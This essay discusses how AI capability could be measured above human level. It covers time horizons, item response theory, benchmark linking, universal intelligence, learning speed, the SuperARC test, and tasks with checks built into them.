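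This also affects forecasts. Suppose a horizon of eight hours doubles every six months. After ten years and 20 doublings, it is about 8.4 million hours, or 4,200 years of full-time work. That is enormous but finite, so a steady exponential trend never reaches a system that beats people at every length. If each doubling took 10 percent less time than the one before, the total time for all the doublings would be

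6 + 5.4 + 4.86 + … = 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months,

and the horizon would be infinite after five years. The AI Futures Project favors a trend that speeds up, partly for this reason, but lets users of its model choose a different one. The infinity would not mean that the system had unlimited abilities. It would mean only that there was no longer any length of task at which a person was the better choice.

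This problem doesn't arise if a horizon means only that the system succeeds half the time, with no comparison to what people would achieve. Two superhuman systems could then have horizons of 1,000 and 10,000 years. But nobody has worked on anything for 1,000 years, so testers would have to use the combined working time of a team. The smallest group that fits Genewein and colleagues' definition, 10,000 experts for ten years, provides 100,000 years of work, about 25 doublings above an eight-hour day. However, combined time is a poor substitute for one person's time. Even if a hundred specialists could build a satellite in a year, one of them might not be able to build it in a hundred years.

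Some tasks have no known human working time because no person has finished them. In November 2026, AI systems helped produce a machine-verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026). Mathematicians had failed to prove the conjecture for 167 years, but that period suggests at most that the human working time would be long. If one system found a proof in an hour and another needed a month, both would have done a task with the same unknown human working time.

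A task can also take humans infinite time without being especially hard for a machine. If people can't learn to tell a person's sex from a photograph of the retina, as some programs can, an extra year with the photograph won't help them, even though a fairly simple program could do the task in seconds. Chess has the same problem in a milder form. A grandmaster with a week per move would play better than one with five minutes, but perhaps still not as well as Stockfish, in which case no amount of human time corresponds to the program's skill.

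### Faster, more numerous or smarter

Working time and group size measure different advantages that a machine can have over people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes three kinds of superintelligence in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds that together far outperform any existing organization. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

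The differences show up when part of the work has to happen in a fixed order. Suppose a project would take one expert 100 years, and a tenth of it consists of steps that each depend on the one before. If *n* equally fast workers share the rest perfectly, the project takes

10 + 90/*n* years.

A group of 20,000 experts needs ten years for the steps that must be done in order and less than two days for the work it can divide among its members. A million AI copies working at human speed would shorten only the divisible work, so they would still need ten years. Running 20,000 copies ten times faster would cut the total to about one year. Genewein and colleagues' requirement that an ASI be ten times faster than the human group is therefore hard to meet with extra copies alone. Faster thinking would not always be enough either, since some steps involve waiting for a cell culture to grow or a bridge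 to settle.

A quality superintelligence might see a shorter route that none of the 20,000 experts would have found. The difference between people and other animals gives some idea of what Bostrom means, since neither a million dogs nor a dog that thought a thousand times faster would prove a theorem.

Most of the advantages of digital systems that Genewein and colleagues list fit this division. Faster input, output and internal processing add speed. Exact copying strengthens a collective, and so does transferring what one copy has learned directly to the others. A much larger working memory is harder to classify, because it may only save time on looking things up, or it may let a system notice connections that nobody could see with only part of the problem in mind.

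Bostrom's three forms are kinds of superintelligence rather than degrees of it. A system that thinks twice as fast as a person has the same type of advantage as one that thinks a million times as fast, though only the second would be superintelligent. One system can also have all three advantages at once. Bostrom argues that any of the forms could eventually create the other two, so they differ more in how a system would work at first than in what it could lead to.

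Still, the division helps explain why the human yardsticks stop working where they do. Thinking speed and the number of copies have natural units, so an evaluator can report that a system runs 50 times faster than a person, or in 10,000 copies, and use either number to compare two superhuman systems. Quality has no such unit, so if a system has ideas that no group of people would reach in any amount of time, adding more people or years to the comparison can't show how far ahead it is of another system that also has such ideas.

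## Could scales without a human yardstick extend it?

Several researchers have looked for a measure of AI that, like kilometers per hour for speed, does not depend on comparison with people and could keep rising after a system had outperformed every person and organization. To extend the DeepMind scale, such a measure would have to distinguish among systems that outperform the best human, cover a wide range of intellectual tasks, and give verifiable results.

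### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Exam designers use a method called item response theory, which places test takers and questions on the same scale. Burnell and colleagues suggest it as a way to score AI systems on each cognitive faculty. A common version gives the chance that a test taker answers a question correctly as

*P* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−*a*(*θ* − *b*)</sup>),

where *θ* is the test taker's ability, *b* is the question's difficulty, and *a* is how sharply the question separates strong test takers from weak ones. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 percent. Elo ratings use a formula of the same form, with an opponent in place of the question.

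Suppose the best person has an ability of 2, system A has 4, system B has 6, and *a* is 1 for every question.

| | Question of difficulty 0 | Difficulty 4 | Difficulty 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best person | 88% | 12% | 2% |
| System A | 98% | 50% | 12% |
| System B | 99.8% | 88% | 50% |

Both systems outperform the best person on all three questions, so both would be at Level 5 of the DeepMind scale, but their abilities are two points apart. Each point multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.7, so B's odds are about 7.4 times A's on any question. This gives the difference between two superhuman systems a definite meaning, which percentiles can't do, but only if real results follow the curve.

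Testers can estimate each system's ability and each question's difficulty without testing any people. They find the values that best fit a record of which systems answered which questions correctly. But they need questions hard enough that systems get some wrong. If two systems answer every question correctly, the best-fitting ability for both is infinite, and the test can't distinguish them. Every test therefore has a limit on the ability it can measure, even though the scale itself has no maximum.

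### Joining many tests

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to whole tests instead of single questions. It replaces *θ* with a model's capability and *b* with a test's difficulty, so the formula predicts the model's percentage score on the test.

The data consist of 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 tests, about a fifth of the possible pairings. The method can compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models link the tests they did take. An old model and a new one might have no test in common because the old one's tests are now too easy to be worth running. If a model from the years between took both sets, its scores show how much harder the newer tests are.

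Only differences between scores matter, as with Elo ratings, so Ho and colleagues fixed the zero point by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common sense, to 0. The table gives some of the capabilities they estimated.

| Model | Capability |
|---|---|
| Claude 2.0 | 1.40 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.81 |
| o1, high setting | 2.28 |
| o3, high setting | 2.51 |
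| GPT-5, high setting | 2.65 |

The best models improved by about 0.55 points a year on the joined scale. On WinoGrande alone, the formula predicts 83 percent for GPT-4 and 93 percent for GPT-5, so later models could score at most 7 percentage points above GPT-5's predicted score. The joined scale can still measure further improvement because it includes harder tests.

Epoch AI's capability index uses this method on a different numerical scale. The scale has no maximum, and GPT-6 Astra holds the record for mathematics with a score of 170.

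The scale depends on a supply of tests that the best models can't yet pass. When Ho and colleagues published their results, the hardest tests were still well beyond the best models. Less than a year later, GPT-6 Astra scored close to the maximum on a revised version of one of those tests, FrontierMath Tier 4. New tests also get unreliable difficulty ratings at first. If nearly every model scores close to zero, it is hard to tell from the scores how difficult the test is, and Ho and colleagues think their method overestimates the difficulty.

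A single number also hides differences between kinds of ability. Claude models did better than the formula predicted on a programming test and worse on a test of locating places from images, while Google's Gemini models showed roughly the reverse. The number depends on the choice of tests too. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their tests lean towards mathematics and reasoning, and that splitting one test into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

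A capability of 4 is also hard to interpret. Ho and colleagues offer two ways to read the numbers. One is to use a familiar improvement, such as that from GPT-4 to GPT-5, as a unit. The other is to convert capability into METR's time horizons, which correlate closely with it (*R*² = 0.85), but METR measures those horizons in human working time.

This scale could nevertheless extend the DeepMind levels fairly directly. If the best people took the same tests, their positions on the scale would mark where Level 5 starts, and testers could report how far above that a system was. Nobody seems to have done this, and finding the best people would be as hard as before.

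### Rating tasks by what they demand

Item response theory is also poorly suited to tracking AI over many years because its estimates depend on which systems and questions are in the pool. A new generation of models can therefore change the scores of old ones. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, avoid this by rating each question before any system has answered it.

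Eleven of the 18 scales cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and understanding other minds, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover other sources of difficulty, such as a question's length. Written guidelines describe levels 0 to 5 on each scale, with examples. GPT-4o, a language model, used these guidelines to rate 16,108 questions from 20 existing tests, producing 289,944 ratings. On a sample, its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

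A system's ability on a scale is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions that aren't more demanding in some other way. A 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, a fairly small model, had abilities of 4.5 in quantitative reasoning and 4.3 in logical reasoning. It scored 90.5 percent on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics whose typical question demands level 2 in quantitative reasoning and level 1 in logical reasoning. It scored 13.3 percent on the hard version of OlymMATH, a set of olympiad problems that demand around level 4 and sometimes level 5.

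The ratings also help predict which questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues measure this with a statistic that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect predictions. Averaged over 15 models, it was 0.84 for questions from tests familiar to the predictor and 0.75 for questions from tests new to it. A model's average score on a test gives the same prediction for every question, so it gets 0.5.

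The scales have no top in principle, and Zhou and colleagues argue that level 6 should mean twice the demand of level 3. But the levels stop at "5 or above", and the test collection contains very few good questions that hard. To estimate abilities, they assume that every system fails at level 20, and they give that assumption half the weight when they fit each curve. If a system answered nearly everything up to level 5, its estimated ability would depend heavily on the assumed failure at level 20, where there is no data.

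The levels also depend on people. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) explained in a preprint of the same title that a question is roughly at level *l* if a group of 10<sup>*l*</sup> people has a 95 percent chance of including somebody who answers it correctly. By the rule of three, about three people in 100,000 can answer a question at level 5. A question that nobody can answer has no level, as on the similar scale by Romero and colleagues.

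Testers could replace the people with something else they can count, such as the steps in a chain of reasoning, an option discussed in the preprint. But each scale would then have its own unit, and nobody could say whether ten more steps of logic equalled a given amount of extra chemistry. The 18 scales are comparable with each other because they all count people. Above the human range, testers would lose that common unit and could either find another or keep the scales separate.

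### A score over every possible environment

Shane Legg helped to create a measure with no human reference point long before he co-wrote the DeepMind scale. In 2007, he and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed it as

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> *V*(*π*, *μ*).

Here *π* is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing actions, and *μ* is an environment, such as a game or a simulated laboratory. After each action, the environment returns an observation and a reward. *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's complexity, defined as the length in bits of the shortest computer program that produces it. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer could simulate. The result, Υ (upsilon), is the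 agent's universal intelligence.

The factor 2<sup>−*K*(*μ*)</sup> gives simple environments more weight. Suppose there were only three environments, with complexities of 2, 3 and 5 bits. Their weights would be 1/4, 1/8 and 1/32.

| | 2 bits | 3 bits | 5 bits | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A's reward | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.328 |
| Agent B's reward | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.353 |
| Highest possible reward | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.406 |

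B earns nine times as much as A in the most complex environment, yet its total is only 8 percent higher.

The full sum has infinitely many terms but can't exceed 1. No reward is greater than 1, and the weights add up to at most 1 if the programming language marks where each program ends, so that no complete program is the beginning of another. Υ therefore has a maximum, but it is set by the best possible agent instead of the best person, which leaves room for any number of different scores between theirs.

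The best possible agent is AIXI, which Hutter had described several years earlier. At each step, AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. It uses the same weights as the formula for Υ, so no agent can score higher. AIXI ranks first by definition rather than by testing. A specialist that knew the rules of one game from the start could still beat it at that game. AIXI is the basis of Universal AI, the theoretical limit that Genewein and colleagues describe.

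This measure separates superhuman systems and covers more tasks than any other, but nobody can calculate it. No program can find *K*(*μ*) in every case, because proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out every shorter one, and no general method can tell which of those run forever. AIXI is uncomputable for similar reasons. Testers can only approximate Υ, as Legg and Joel Veness did in 2011 by running simple learning programs in a large sample of randomly generated environments.

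A sample would mostly contain very simple environments. The rules of chess would probably take hundreds of bits or more to write down, and a single environment of 300 bits has a weight of about 5 × 10<sup>−91</sup>, so an enormous improvement in one such task would have no visible effect on Υ. Progress across a huge number of complex environments could visibly change Υ, but most of those environments would be meaningless to people. Two systems could have almost the same score and differ greatly in their ability to run a hospital.

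The score also depends on the programming language used to measure complexity, known as the reference machine. Switching to another general-purpose language changes any program's length by at most a fixed number of bits, *c*, because one language can simulate the other. But a difference of *c* bits can change the weights by a factor of 2<sup>*c*</sup>, which is about a thousand for 10 bits and 10<sup>30</sup> for 100.

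If somebody invents a language with a one-bit command for "play chess against a grandmaster", that environment has a weight of 1/2. Stockfish would earn nearly half of all the available reward, and an agent that was excellent at everything except chess could not earn more than the other half. Jan Leike and Hutter proved in 2015 that a suitable choice of machine can bring any computable agent's score arbitrarily close to the maximum. Agreeing to use a very simple language would prevent tricks like the chess command, but there are many simple languages, and the theory doesn't specify which one to use.

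Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, reject the measure because no system with finite resources could do well in so many environments. They cite the "no free lunch" theorem, but its simplest form gives every possible problem equal weight, while Υ gives more weight to simple ones, so some agents score higher than others. A measure can also be useful even if nothing can reach the top of it, just as the temperature scale is useful even though no refrigerator can reach absolute zero.

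### Speed of learning

Goldfeder and colleagues, including the AI researcher Yann LeCun, would measure how quickly a system learns new tasks. They propose that the field aim for Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI), a system that can learn to exceed people at anything important they do and can also do useful things that people can't.

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that people are specialists too. Evolution made people good at what they needed for survival, and they seem general only because they don't notice what they can't do. Even Magnus Carlsen, the researchers say, is not good at chess compared with a computer. They therefore consider matching people too narrow a goal. But a list of everything a system should be able to do would never be complete. Measuring how fast a system learns avoids the need for such a list, because testers can use any task that is new to the system.

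Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk object that human brains are extremely general, since they could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have enough of these, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. This dispute is about the word "general" and doesn't settle whether learning speed is a good measure. The difficulties with that measure are more practical.

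Learning speed can separate superhuman systems. If one system needs ten practice games to learn an unfamiliar game well enough to beat any person, and another needs 1,000, the first learned a hundred times faster. But testers have to set a target, and this measure ignores any improvement after a system reaches it. The faster learner might stop improving after its tenth game, while the slower one goes on to beat it every time. A fuller measure would include the level each system finally reached, but that would bring back the problem of measuring performance above human level.

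The result also depends on whether testers count hours or examples, because a system with more computing power may need fewer hours but the same number of examples. Prior knowledge complicates the result too. A model trained on most of the internet has seen something similar to almost any task people can describe, so its quick success might be memory more than learning. Invented tasks reduce this problem, but like any other test, a test built from them can't measure further improvement once systems score near the maximum, as GPT-6 Astra did on ARC-AGI-3.

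Goldfeder and colleagues also classify the DeepMind scale's definition of AGI as unfeasible, because a system with finite resources can't perform well on so many tasks without learning them first. This objection seems too strong. The scale requires a system to do most human intellectual tasks, not all computable ones, and the best systems of late 2026 are already close to its Competent level. The definition of SAI has a similar problem of scope, since somebody would have to decide which tasks are important.

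### Compression as a test of intelligence

The ideas behind AIXI also led to a test that researchers have tried on real models. In *SuperARC* (2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues present what they call a test for artificial superintelligence. Hector Zenil, the senior researcher, describes it as "a step towards an objective, universal test" in King's College London's *New study introduces a test for artificial superintelligence*.

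SuperARC relies on a link between compression and understanding. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 and writes "even numbers" has found a rule that is shorter than a long list and also predicts the next number. Someone who copies the list has found nothing. The researchers gave language models 100 short sequences of zeros and ones and asked for a formula that would reproduce each one. They sorted the correct answers into three groups: copies of the sequence, lists of the positions where the ones occur, and everything else, which they regard as real attempts to find a rule. The score is

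*φ* = *δ*<sub>1</sub>*ρ*<sub>1</sub> + *δ*<sub>2</sub>*ρ*<sub>2</sub>/10 + *δ*<sub>3</sub>*ρ*<sub>3</sub>/100,

where *ρ*<sub>1</sub> is the share of sequences with a correct rule, *ρ*<sub>2</sub> the share with a correct list of positions and *ρ*<sub>3</sub> the share with a copy. Each *δ*, between 0 and 1, reflects how much simpler the answers in that group are than the sequences. Copying achieves no compression and gets a *δ* of about 0.76, so a model that copies every sequence scores 0.76/100, or 0.008.

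| System | Its answers | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own method | Correct rules for every sequence, "by design" | 1.000 |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | Correct lists of positions for every sequence | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% rules, 14% lists of positions, 80% wrong | 0.033 |
| ChatGPT-4o-Mini | Copies of every sequence | 0.008 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | All wrong | 0.000 |

A computer can grade SuperARC without an expert by running each answer and checking whether it produces the sequence. Testers can also generate new and harder sequences without limit, so models can't memorize the answers.

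The ranking is much less convincing. The method at the top, with a perfect score, searches through a huge number of tiny programs, and the researchers also use it to measure complexity for the score. They list AIXI with it, though nobody can run AIXI. The top of the table therefore shows what the score rewards rather than how a superintelligence performed.

The bottom of the table is also odd, because a model that copies every sequence outranks one that looks for rules and gets them wrong. As a result, ChatGPT-4o-Mini ranks above ChatGPT-5.2, a much more capable model. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues interpret such results as a decline in basic reasoning from one version to the next, but the results could equally reflect a change in how models respond to the instructions. The penalty for copying also contradicts the theory behind the test, because if a short sequence has no pattern, the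 shortest program that produces it may be one that prints it directly.

The models scored much higher on sequences of ordinary whole numbers, but Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues left those out of the ranking because they think the models had memorized them. They may be right, but the ranking therefore uses only one narrow type of puzzle. They acknowledge that a system could excel at SuperARC and have no common sense or social intelligence. They also conclude that language models can't generalize beyond their training data, which is hard to reconcile with the open mathematical problems that AI systems solved later in 2026.

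Two superhuman systems would probably get similar scores. If both found a correct rule for every sequence, only *δ*<sub>1</sub> could separate them, and it levels off quickly as the rule gets simpler. The researchers' formula gives 0.96 for a rule half as complex as the sequence and 0.995 for one a third as complex. Harder sequences might separate the systems better, but only by their ability to find rules in sequences.

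### Who can mark the answers?

Most tests of general ability need people to write the questions and decide which answers are right. This becomes harder as systems get better than the people who mark their answers.

*TheoPhysEval* (2026), a test by Chandra and colleagues, is an early example of the problem. It has 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, each of which would typically take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra got the right final answer to 49 of them, at an average cost of under $3 per problem. Several of its answers at first counted as wrong, but the researchers checked them and found that the model was right and the human solutions contained errors.

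If the official answers to a 100-question test include five unnoticed mistakes, a system that answers everything correctly scores 95 percent, while a weaker system that makes the same mistakes as the experts scores 100. Testers can correct this by investigating each disagreement, as they did for *TheoPhysEval*, but they won't find the mistakes that the system and the experts share. Investigating also requires people who can follow the system's reasoning, which is feasible for a one-day calculation but might not be for one that would take a physicist 20 years.

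The *TheoPhysEval* problems all have answers that human experts could work out, so a score of 49 out of 50 can't show how far beyond the experts a system is. The problems also don't cover all of physics research. The paper discusses why AI agents had not yet led any breakthroughs in theoretical physics despite such results. The agents did almost as well without web search or the relevant papers, and the researchers suspect that the models had memorized much of the literature.

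Even much easier tests are hard for people to mark. When Zhou and colleagues built their collection, GPT-4o flagged some of the official answers as almost certainly wrong. A researcher with a background in computer science checked 50 of these, agreed with the model on 32 percent, disagreed on 6 percent, and could not tell for the other 62 percent. Zhou and colleagues removed all the flagged questions, and later about 12 percent of the rest because two AI models could not agree on whether an answer was correct. Removing these questions makes the scores more reliable, but it may also eliminate some of the hardest ones, which could help tell the best systems apart.

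### Tasks with a built-in check

Some answers are much easier to check than to find. For example, splitting a 600-digit number into its two prime factors might take a computer longer than anyone could wait, but any computer can multiply the factors and confirm the result instantly.

Formal proofs are the most important example. A program such as Lean checks every step of a proof written in its language, so no person has to follow the proof. Genewein and colleagues mention that many of the manuscripts by OpenAI's mathematics model came with Lean proofs. People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended problem, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof. Two superhuman systems could therefore be compared by how many of a set of unsolved problems each one proves, without relying on official solutions that might be wrong.

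Design problems can go further and give a score with no human limit. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that found faster ways to multiply matrices, the tables of numbers behind most AI computation. Anyone can verify such a method and count its steps, and a method with fewer steps is better whether or not anyone knows the smallest possible number. The same applies to shorter delivery routes and faster programs.

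The rules of a game determine who has won, so systems can be compared with each other even when people can no longer compete with them, as Elo ratings for chess engines show. General systems could play many kinds of games, including new ones and some that involve negotiation. However, the ratings would measure only performance in games, and a weak player that exploits one blind spot can upset the ranking, as an adversary did against the Go program KataGo.

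Forecasts cover a wider range of subjects, from elections to the results of experiments, and can eventually be checked against what happens. A common measure of their accuracy is the Brier score, (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If two systems give an event probabilities of 90 and 70 percent and it happens, they score 0.01 and 0.09.

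Luck makes small differences in skill hard to detect. Suppose a certain type of event happens 70 percent of the time, and nobody can predict it better than that. A system that always says 70 percent has an average squared error of 0.21, and one that always says 60 percent has an average of 0.22. The expected difference would reach twice its standard error only after about 340 independent forecasts. Forecasts about the next month can supply that many fairly soon. Forecasts about the effects of a new school curriculum or a climate policy may take decades to check, and both systems will be obsolete by then.

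Item response theory could put many of these tasks on one scale, since it needs only a record of who succeeded at what. The scale would have no human ceiling, and most results could be checked by computer or against later events. It would cover mathematics, programming, design, games and prediction, which is much more than a chess rating covers but less than the DeepMind scale requires of a general system. Teaching a class, settling a family dispute and writing a novel have no built-in check. Their quality depends largely on what people want and value, so people would still have to judge the results. Two systems would then count as different only if the judges could tell them apart.
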